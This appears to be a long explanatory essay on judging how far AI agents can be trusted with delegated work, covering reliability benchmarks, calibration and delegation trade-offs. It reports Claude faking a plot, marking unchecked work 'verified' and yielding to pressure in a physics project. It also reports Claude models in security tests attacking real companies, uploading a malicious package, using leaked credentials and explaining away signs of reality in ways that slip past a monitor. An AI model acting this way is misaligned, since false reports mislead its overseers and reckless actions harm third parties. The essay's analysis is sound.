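In 2024 it looked doubtful that users could trust AI systems even with easy tasks. If so, they could manage without any of these scales. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. They rated each question's difficulty by people's estimates of how likely the average person was to fail it.

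The models generally did worse on questions that people expected to be harder. But with few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on science questions, they made errors even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. The newer models almost always gave an answer, whereas the early ones often produced nothing usable. Mistakes therefore became harder to recognise, and people who reviewed the answers often accepted wrong ones.

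These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the study left out reasoning models and models that use tools. But later generations still made mistakes on easy problems. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes measuring a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. GPT-5.2 answered incorrectly when asked whether the string 11000 contains an even or odd number of ones, so its horizon on that task was less than five digits.

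The best evidence on recent models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. It consists of questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers included a question only if at least one of the models available at the time got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. The final set has 136 questions, each in four versions that differ in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered every version six times without tools. Most of these models were released after the researchers had finished writing the questions.

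The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, which means 16 correct answers in a row. The average for these five models was 85.8%.

That drop is smaller than random errors would produce. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The errors must therefore cluster in a minority of the questions, while the models get most of the others right every time. Because these errors keep occurring in the same places, users can learn to avoid them.

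People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. On a single try, the best models now beat the average participant at questions chosen because people find them easy. The 85.8% has no human equivalent, because nobody asked the participants the same question 16 times. The models probably do even better on easy questions in general, because each question in this set is one that a recent model had already answered wrongly.

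A careful user of one of the best models can now rely on its answers to most easy text questions, which wasn't true in 2024. This isn't true of every model, and the official may not know which one her agent runs on. For the weakest of the 18, the share of questions it got right at least once in 16 tries was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right every time.

Models can fail in other ways on longer jobs. *Beyond accuracy* evaluated twelve models for automating medical assessment and ran each three times. Several made no mistakes when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. Someone who tried one of these models only once, on a good run, would have ranked it among the best.

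### Gans's bridge

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a simple explanation of why users may encounter more errors from an AI system than its average performance suggests. It treats the tasks a user might bring as points along a line. The system has the right answer at some points and has to guess at the others from the nearest points with known answers. Its guesses are less accurate where those known points are farther apart.

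Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span she experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she can accept up to 6 metres, she would be wrong to cross on the basis of the simple average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why bus passengers wait longer than they expect from the timetable, because more of them arrive during the long gaps. When pylons stand at random, the span a walker experiences is on average twice as long as the average span.

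In Gans's model, the expected error at any point is the distance to the left pylon times the distance to the right pylon, divided by the length of the span. The error is zero at a pylon and highest in the middle of a span, where it reaches 0.5 on the short spans and 2 on the long ones. It averages one-sixth of the span's length.

Suppose that using the system is worth 1 minus the expected error, and that not using it is worth nothing. Someone who goes by the average span expects to gain 0.17 per task (1 − 5/6) but loses 0.13 (1 − 6.8/6). A user who can see the pylons uses the system only on the short spans and within 1.17 metres of each end of the long ones, which together make up 43% of the bridge. She gains 0.24 per task, averaged over the whole bridge. Both use the same system, so the difference comes entirely from knowing where it is reliable.

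Whether a real test score understates the risk depends on which tasks people give the AI. The calculation assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, while the score gives each span equal weight. If users spent 80% of their time on the short spans, they would experience an average span of only 3.2 metres, and the score would overstate the risk. This may well be true of common requests, since AI companies have good reason to train their models on what people ask most, but it is less likely for rarer ones, such as questions about rental rules in small towns.

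The bridge also shows why a system can improve a great deal and stay just as uneven. Doubling the number of pylons evenly shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Errors become smaller everywhere, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. The average span length over the distance she walks is 3.4 metres, still 36% above the simple average of 2.5 metres.

A developer has to fill the long gaps to reduce the unevenness, but the simple average gives no incentive to do so. If the developer can add only one pylon to each 10-metre stretch, the average span falls to 3.33 metres wherever the pylon goes. The walker's average falls from 6.8 to 3.6 metres if the pylon goes in the middle of the long span, but only to 6.6 metres if it goes in the middle of the short one.

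Learning where an AI is reliable can take a long time. Gans considers a user who assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability and always checks the kind of task she is least sure about. He derives an upper limit on her remaining uncertainty after a given number of checks. The limit falls slowly if reliability changes abruptly between similar tasks, and more slowly still if tasks differ in many ways. If reliability changes as abruptly as in the bridge example and tasks differ in only one respect, such as the size of the city, halving the limit takes roughly four times as many checks. If they differ in five respects, it takes roughly 64 times as many.

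This suggests that a user can learn to judge an agent well on a narrow, repeated job and still judge it poorly on other work. The official could learn fairly quickly how it handles rental ordinances in large cities, but she would learn much less about whether to trust it with a traffic study, a grant application or a contract.

The model is a thought experiment and includes no measurements of any real system. It also greatly simplifies by assuming that reliability depends on the distance to known tasks. Researchers still know little about what causes jaggedness in large models. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that we rarely know which intermediate results a task requires, or whether a large system computes and uses them.

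### Strengths and weak spots in late 2026

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes leading systems as matching or exceeding human baselines on some tests but still not stable enough in complex real-world tasks. This summary is fair, but a user also needs to know where the systems are weak.

The clearest difference is in vision. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 58% of the questions include an image, but failures of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helps much less on questions with images than on text questions.

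*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested harder visual tasks in July. Its 85 questions require looking at an image repeatedly, for example to follow a tangled rope from one end to the other or count the patches of cloth that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs got between 24.7% and 50.6%, partly because they often didn't notice when a program had failed. Some models released since then may do better.

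Long chains of reasoning are another weak spot. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found logical errors in proofs that models had written, then showed each model its own faulty steps separately. The models recognised every one as an error and rated most of them as trivial. They evidently had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it reliably in long proofs.

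Mollick, a co-author of the consultants' paper, describes a different limit in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing). GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, reproduced and updated twelve medical reviews in two days, a task that traditionally takes about twelve years of work. It was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to finish the job because of them.

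| Kind of work | Strength | Weak spot |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proves conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades | Makes trivial slips within long proofs, unless something checks each step |
| Short, easy questions | The best models are right 96% to 98% of the time | Some questions go wrong repeatedly, mostly ones with images |
| Images | Near the top of the scale on common tests with charts and exam questions | Following lines and comparing shapes: 10.6% at best without tools, against 96.1% for people |
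| Reviewing documents | Twelve years of medical reviewing in two days | Can't obtain a file or a fact that isn't in reach |

A student's profile would be very different. Few students could do anything in the second column at that level, but almost all of them could trace the rope.

The table describes the best models, but a model's profile also depends on its settings. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The model solved 51% of them at medium reasoning effort and 25% at low effort. If a user's agent switches to a cheaper setting to save money, its performance could drop even though the model is the same.

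These differences may not matter for long. Mollick discusses a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which AI abilities grow so fast that even the weak ones overtake people's. The jaggedness index would not necessarily fall if this happened. A model that scores +3 on one task and +1 on another has an index of 1, the same as a model that scores +1 and −1, but it beats the average person at both tasks. The best models have already reached something like this on short text questions.

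Mollick doubts it will happen everywhere soon. He points out that a single missing ability, such as lasting memory, can prevent AI from doing a whole job. When a developer fixes such a gap, progress can be sudden. For example, AI systems could plan a good slide deck long before they could draw one, and the slides improved abruptly once image generation improved.

The most useful part of this profile for the official is the difference between text and images. Most of her table comes from the text of ordinances, which current models read well. But some cities allow short-term rentals only in certain districts and show the boundaries on a zoning map. A student would have little trouble following a boundary along a street and seeing which side a block is on. An agent could easily get it wrong, so she should look at those maps herself.

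## How an agent's conduct differs from a student's

A capability profile doesn't describe how an agent presents its work, and the presentation is most of what the official sees. The rental report might end with a note saying that the agent checked all fifty rows against the cities' current codes. If a good student had written that note, the official would justifiably relax a little.

### What "I checked it" is worth

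Suppose 80% of the rows are right. A student marks a row as checked after going back to the ordinance, so the mark is on 90% of the right rows and 20% of the wrong ones. A marked row is then right 95% of the time (0.72 / 0.76), and an unmarked row 33% of the time (0.08 / 0.24). If an agent marks 95% of rows whether or not they are right, its marks give no information about which rows are right. Its marked rows are right 80% of the time, the same as the rows overall.

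Polish and a confident tone are weaker evidence of sound content in an agent's report than in a student's. A student needs days to produce a tidy report, and one who makes that effort has usually worked hard on the content too. Students also tend to hedge when they are unsure of a point, because they expect their supervisor to ask about it. An agent can format a weak report as neatly as a strong one, with almost no effort.

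### Schwartz's second-year project

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the fullest account of supervising an AI system as one would a student. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, wrote it as a guest post for the website of Anthropic, which makes the system he used. That is a reason to discount his praise, such as his advice that students buy the $20 subscription because it will change their lives. His long description of the system's failures is more useful for deciding what to trust.

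In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation of the kind he gives second-year students. First-year theory students in his department mostly take classes. In their second year they get well-defined projects, often follow-ups to earlier studies, that are sure to work and easy for him to check. More advanced students choose their own directions and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. AI systems could already do the coursework, so a second-year project was the natural next test. If Claude failed where he knew the method and could check every step, it would certainly fail on something more open-ended.

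When electrons and positrons collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles. Physicists describe the spray's shape with a number called the C-parameter. The standard approximations give nonsense at one value of this number, called the "Sudakov shoulder", and the project was to calculate a sensible prediction there.

Physicists had already done much of the groundwork. The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), builds on a 1997 analysis and a method Schwartz had developed with two colleagues. Schwartz was confident he could do the calculation himself.

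Schwartz first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then set rules for coaching Claude. He could give it only text instructions, and he could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. He could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if he had obtained them through text prompts too.

Claude, GPT and Gemini drafted a plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude summarized each task in a separate file so that it could look up earlier results. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The paper went through more than 110 drafts in about two weeks.

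### Mistakes a supervisor would expect

Anyone who has supervised students would recognise much of what Schwartz found. Claude could not test its own results unaided, so Schwartz had to lead it through the field's standard checks, such as whether a new formula agrees with the older approximation where the older one works. Each check exposed mistakes in the equations or the code, as Schwartz says it would have with a student. He decided he had to verify every step himself, which he would also have done on a student's first project.

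The most serious mistake was at the very beginning, in the paper's central formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had carried something over from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the problem right away either. He needed hours to work out what was wrong. He then told Claude which part to derive again from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and redid the calculations.

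A student could easily have made the same mistake, but Claude worked much faster. Schwartz estimates that a student who didn't know how to do one of the standard checks might take two weeks over it, while Claude took about five minutes. With Claude doing the checks, almost all the time the work still takes is the supervisor's. A user who couldn't have found the wrong formula would have had a professional-looking paper before Christmas and no way of knowing that its results were wrong.

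### Mistakes a supervisor would not expect

Schwartz writes that no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. A supervisor normally sees a student's work while it is still rough, and the gaps show where the student is struggling. Schwartz didn't see the problems in Claude's draft until he read it closely, because its equations seemed right and its plots matched expectations.

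Schwartz then found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree, instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. In the worst case, he had asked for a plot of the final prediction with an uncertainty band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one source was too large and dropped it, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The corrected plot in the published paper looks similar to the faked one, so a reader could not have spotted the problem by eye.

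Students sometimes fudge a plot, but supervisors treat that as misconduct and don't plan each week's meeting around the possibility. They can take most plots on trust in large part because students know the rule and risk their careers by breaking it.

Claude also wrote "verified" where it had checked nothing. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas agreed with the known approximation, it produced documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. When he asked it to look for mistakes, it tended to find one and stop, so he had to repeat the request until it found nothing new. After a few days of corrections, Claude reported no further errors, but the central formula was still wrong.

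Pressing Claude harder could make things worse, because after a while it gave whatever answer Schwartz seemed to want. A supervisor presses a student partly to see whether the student can defend an answer. If a system gives way regardless, a changed answer is poor evidence that the first one was wrong. Written rules from Schwartz improved Claude's behaviour slightly. One banned phrases such as "this becomes", which can hide a missing step, and required Claude to show the calculation or admit that it didn't know.

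The smaller errors were a mixture.

| What Claude did | Would a supervisor of second-year students expect it? |
|---|---|
| Simplified a formula to match other examples, ignoring what was special about this case | Yes |
| Left forgotten sections and repetitions in the draft | Yes |
| Kept returning to textbook conventions after writing down different ones | At first, but most students would stop after a few corrections |
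| Stated without derivation that an effect was linear when it was quadratic | Partly: students guess too, but will often admit it when asked |
| Announced that it was ready for the second stage after 7 of the 14 tasks in the first | No |

The comparison with a student works better for responsibility. Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server's rules forbid it because a model can't take responsibility for a paper. He therefore states in the acknowledgements that Claude performed all the calculations and that he is fully responsible for them. He points out that students are also named as authors of papers they don't fully understand, and that everyone blames the professor when something is wrong.

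### The ranking and how physicists received it

Schwartz concluded that current models were at the level of a second-year student. He thinks they reached first-year level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework for almost any Harvard course, and second-year level by December. His "blunt extrapolation" is that they will reach the level of a PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027.

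He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. Finishing in two weeks was therefore about six to eleven times as fast as working alone, which fits his claim of a tenfold gain. But this is one researcher's estimate for one project that succeeded. He has since tried more ambitious problems with AI, and most of those attempts have failed.

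By the same figures, working with a student takes at least twice as long as working alone, so professors evidently don't take on students to save time. In *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't*, Matt von Hippel, a former particle physicist who blogs as 4gravitons, argues that the main point of a student project is to train the student, and that an AI system that needs as much supervision as a student isn't very useful. His argument is convincing for a professor who wants to teach, but Schwartz wanted a paper and got one much sooner.

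Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, agrees that AI speeds up some work but notes that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased". One of Natelson's colleagues found the tools much less effective on little-explored problems in higher dimensions. This limits how far the ranking applies, because Schwartz deliberately picked a problem with established methods. A student who had reached second-year level on such a problem would also struggle on an unexplored one, but a supervisor would have a better idea of how badly than with an AI.

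Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at Berkeley, draws a different lesson from the errors, writing that in the project "the supervision is the physics" (Karamanis (2026), in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*). He imagines a student, Bob, who gets through his first research project by having an agent do the reading, coding and writing. Karamanis argues that if Bob had been in charge of the project, Claude's mistakes would have gone into the paper unnoticed. The error in the central formula supports this. Karamanis also predicts that stronger models will handle a wider range of problems but still need an expert supervisor. This prediction is less certain, because in some fields, such as mathematics, a computer can now do much of the checking.

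Other scientists have also received polished but empty work from AI. Sokol (2026) reports in *The Last Astronomers* that Cecilia Garraffo, an astrophysicist in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Both failed, but Claude still wrote an impressive-looking paper. Garraffo, who had worked on such theories early in her career, read it and found that it only restated existing ideas in convoluted ways. Sokol also quotes an anonymous student, who took Schwartz's post to imply that students are "obsolete until they become a third-year grad student" but doubted that AI could replace them so easily.

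At a conference in March 2026, Schwartz predicted that language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, replied that the ability to ask good questions was still entirely human (Chua 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). Their views are closer than this exchange suggests, because Schwartz also thinks models lack taste, his term for a sense of which problems might lead somewhere, and Chua reports that both men expect AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

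The forecast for March 2027 looks reasonable if it concerns only how hard a task a model can finish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Science solved a problem that von Hippel had posed as a public challenge, for about $1,000. He doubts that AI could have done it six months earlier. In *It Got to My Field* (2026), he discloses that Anthropic paid him to write about the result, and that another group got most of the same answer at about the same time with much less help from AI. Because the calculation followed a clear recipe and was particularly easy to verify, it is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't show whether users can now believe a model that reports having checked its work.

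Even a good idea means something different when it comes from a model rather than a student. An earlier 4gravitons post describes an OpenAI model that worked for twelve hours and proved a formula about particle scattering. The proof began with an approach that the paper's human authors rarely use, but that others, including Schwartz, had used in recent work. This would be impressive from a student because it would suggest initiative and conversations with people outside the group, but a model trained on papers from the whole field needs no initiative to find that approach. Von Hippel still considers the ability useful, since specialists often miss methods from neighbouring areas.

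### What readers learn from an explanation

Schwartz could test what Claude told him, but most people have to judge an answer from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. In their study, 301 people in the United States read exam or trivia questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from the model's output and not normally shown to users.

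Models had higher internal confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations conveyed very little of the models' internal information about which answers were wrong.

Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Even someone who knew how well these models usually did could have guessed too high. But the selection doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

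In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third kind stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers trusted explanations that said "I am not sure" much less than those that said "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. With long explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% when they got no explanation.

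The official's report is sixty pages long, so it could easily have the same effect on her. The agent may have found a lot, or it may only have written a lot about what it found. The same is true of a student who turns in a long report, but a student has to do more work to fill the pages.

Readers' judgements improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this improvement by selecting suitable cases from the second experiment, not by testing new readers. Readers still did not choose more accurate answers themselves, since they rarely knew enough to improve on the model's. The official is better placed, because she can open the ordinance if the agent flags a row as doubtful.

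The models in these experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now very old, so the effect of length on readers is more likely to hold today than the figures for the models' internal confidence.

### Stated confidence on easy and hard questions

The official could also ask the agent how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

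One set of questions was about life expectancy. A model had to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and an age they had already reached. It then stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Because the researchers could calculate the real probability from US life tables, they could make the questions harder without changing the subject.

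| Life expectancy questions | Average stated confidence | Average real probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year (hardest), all models | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years (easiest), all models | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| All questions, five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| All questions, six other models | 66.5% | 52.8% |

The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. People make the same errors, so in this respect an agent does resemble a student. If the pattern holds for the rental report, the agent will be too confident about how strictly a city enforces its rules and not confident enough about a fee printed in the ordinance.

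Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better. Their overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points for every 10 percentage points by which a question became harder, compared with 7.3 points for the other models. But these questions are unusually well suited to estimating confidence, because the answers depend on known statistics that the models may have seen in training. There are no such statistics for whether a small town has repealed an ordinance. Michael and colleagues also measured confidence in short answers, whereas an agent can make mistakes at many more points in a forty-minute job.

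An agent's stated confidence is also hard to interpret because a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the chance that a particular answer is right from the chance that the model answers the question correctly in general. The models in the paper got some questions wrong on one run even though they answered them correctly almost every time. An agent that reports 90% confidence for a row could be right about its usual performance and still have got that row wrong.

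The official can't easily look up how well a current model's confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. They also explain how training can make calibration worse. Most benchmarks give the same zero for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer, so a model does better by guessing. Students learn to guess in multiple-choice exams for the same reason, but they also work for supervisors who would much rather hear "I don't know" than a guess.

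### Explaining away the evidence

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model was instructed to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, before it had found a fourth incident. At the time, it considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, concluding that the models had discounted evidence and acted recklessly. It had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, much as a supervisor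 does when accepting an agent's statement that its work is "verified".

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, to get the fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

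To find out whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received from the systems around it, without the earlier context. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model's reasoning clearly identified evidence as real at only 1% of its steps, described the output as part of the simulation at 72%, and didn't address whether it was real at 27%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the systems were real, while the original was busy with a task. That could explain why the original didn't address the question at some steps, but not why it reached the wrong answer at others.

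Recognising that the target might be real wasn't enough to change what the model did. The researchers restarted it just before it committed to the upload and strengthened the signs of a real system. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger signs. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

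The model also became less likely to follow an instruction within a few turns. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A supervisor who tells a student not to contact anyone outside the project expects the student to follow that instruction for longer.

In one of the other two cases that Anthropic examined in depth, an unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. In the other case, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed from the company's name, which matched the fictional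 target's, that the company was part of the exercise.

People also explain away inconvenient evidence, especially once they have committed to a plan, and these models had started from a false statement about their surroundings. But a level such as "second-year student" or "PhD" wouldn't help anyone predict what happened, because the models had more than enough skill to break into the systems and failed to judge whether they should. Conduct can also change from one model to the next even when the level doesn't. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

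Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out an attack. It found no sign that the models had hidden what they did or pursued goals of their own. The company is assessing its own products, but it has agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate the incidents independently.

The milder habit of explaining evidence away could still affect an ordinary report, and it can mislead whoever reads the explanation. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. Suppose the official's agent had noticed one of the repeal notices and said in a footnote that it probably referred to an earlier version of the ordinance. The footnote would look like careful work, and she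 would have to open the ordinance to learn that the city had repealed the current version.

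## Deciding what to delegate and how much to check

A footnote that explains away a repeal notice does harm only if the official uses the row without opening the ordinance. She doesn't have time to open all fifty ordinances, so she has to decide which rows to accept, which to check and which to do herself. That decision depends on how reliable the agent is on each row, what a correct row is worth to her, how much trouble a wrong one would cause, and how good she is at spotting errors.

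### The decision rule

Let p be the local reliability, v the value of a correct result, and c the cost of an error that nobody notices. Doing the task yourself counts as zero, so v is what you gain by getting a correct result without doing the work. If you use the output unchecked, your average gain is

p × v − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when the reliability p is above c / (v + c). With v = 100 and c = 900, p must be above 90%.

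You could also check the output. Suppose a check costs k and has detection rate d, and that an error you catch is worth nothing, because you throw the output away and do the task yourself. Only the errors you miss now cost you c, so your average gain is

p × v − (1 − p) × (1 − d) × c − k

With k = 30 and d = 0.8, the options compare as follows.

| Local reliability | Gain from accepting unchecked | Gain from delegating and checking | Best choice |
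|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −200 | −14 | Do it yourself |
| 80% | −100 | 14 | Delegate and check |
| 90% | 0 | 42 | Delegate and check |
| 97% | 70 | 62 | Accept |

It is better to do the task yourself below 75%, and checking isn't worthwhile above about 96%.

Suppose a user believes that an agent is 97% reliable when it is actually 80% reliable. He accepts its output, expecting to gain 70 per task, but loses 100 on average. Checking would have gained him 14. With these figures, the opposite mistake does much less harm. A user who believes the agent is 80% reliable when it is actually 97% reliable checks everything and gains 62 instead of 70.

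Checking helps only if the person can recognise an error. If a novice catches 20% of errors instead of 80%, checking the output of an agent that is 80% reliable still loses him 94 per task, hardly better than the 100 he would lose by accepting everything. A check that catches less than a third of errors is never worth doing here. Checking helps most at 90% reliability, where accepting the output and doing the task yourself are equally good. Even there, it prevents an average loss of 90 times the share of errors caught, which exceeds the cost of 30 only if that share is above a third. The novice should do the task himself or, if he can't, find someone who knows the subject to check it.

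Both boundaries move when the loss from an undetected error changes. In the next table, only that loss changes, while v, k and d stay the same.

| Cost of an undetected error | Do it yourself below | Accept unchecked above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 63% |
| 900 | 75% | 96% |
| 9,900 | 97% | 99.6% |

The rule is based on averages, so it suits someone with many similar tasks better than someone with a single task whose failure could ruin her. Using it also requires knowing how reliable the agent is on the task at hand, which, as Gans's bridge showed, can differ greatly from its average reliability.

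### When someone else bears the cost

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse a more general version in which workers also choose how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. They prove that a self-interested worker will do the task by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. Someone who gets slightly better at checking may suddenly go from delegating nothing to delegating everything, because if handing over one task is worthwhile, so is handing over the next one like it.

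The worker's best choice may be bad for the employer. In the paper's main example, workers get the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. A worker who can't check the AI's output and whose effort costs him 1 does the task himself, because delegating would save him 1 but lose him 1.4 on average (10% of 14).

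Suppose the AI then improves to 70%. The worker now loses only 0.7 by delegating, so he hands the task over and gains 0.3. The employer loses 1.3 (5% of 26) and saves 0.3, for a net loss of 1. The better AI has led to worse work, even though the worker knew exactly how reliable it was. Overestimating the AI makes such over-delegation more common.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate a detection rate from records of real work. One clinician diagnosed 38 cases alone and, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. The clinician got 17 completely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15 in about a third less time. By their formula, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The estimate depends on the one-case difference between 14 and 15, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence about clinicians.

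### Why a better model can be used worse

In practice, the user isn't given p and usually infers it from a few results. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this. Their "human generalization function" describes what a person believes about a model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

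For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, their revisions were fairly consistent. A small language model trained on the judgements could, 81% of the time, tell a pair that led people to revise their estimate from one that didn't. It also predicted more revisions after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

These habits can make one model worse to use than another even if it is at least as good on every question. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model learns to give it only arithmetic. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus assumes that it can do all three. Suppose each user has ten questions of each kind, and each right answer gains v = 100 while each wrong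 one loses c = 900. The first user gains 1,000 from ten right answers. The second user gains 2,000 from twenty right answers but loses 9,000 on the other ten, for a net loss of 7,000.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' actual answers. The score gave more weight to belief in wrong answers when users needed more confidence before relying on a model. The required confidence is c / (v + c), as in the decision rule. GPT-4 ranked first when users needed 50% confidence and last when they needed 99%, while Alpaca, a small model, went from last to first.

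The reversal is small. At 99%, all eight scores fell between 0.379 and 0.392, and each came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The score at that level depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and people would have given every model a little over a 60% chance of answering those correctly. Someone who needed 99% confidence wouldn't use a model at those odds. These beliefs came from the trained predictor, not from people who had used the eight models. The results suggest that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, although GPT-4 made far fewer. All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking isn't a sound basis for choosing between current ones.

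### The consultants' experiment

In the best-known test of delegation at work, a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. The final version appeared in a journal in March 2026, and Harvard D3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the results.

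One set of tasks, developing and marketing a new product, was within GPT-4's capabilities. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher in quality. Those who had scored in the lower half on a test beforehand improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

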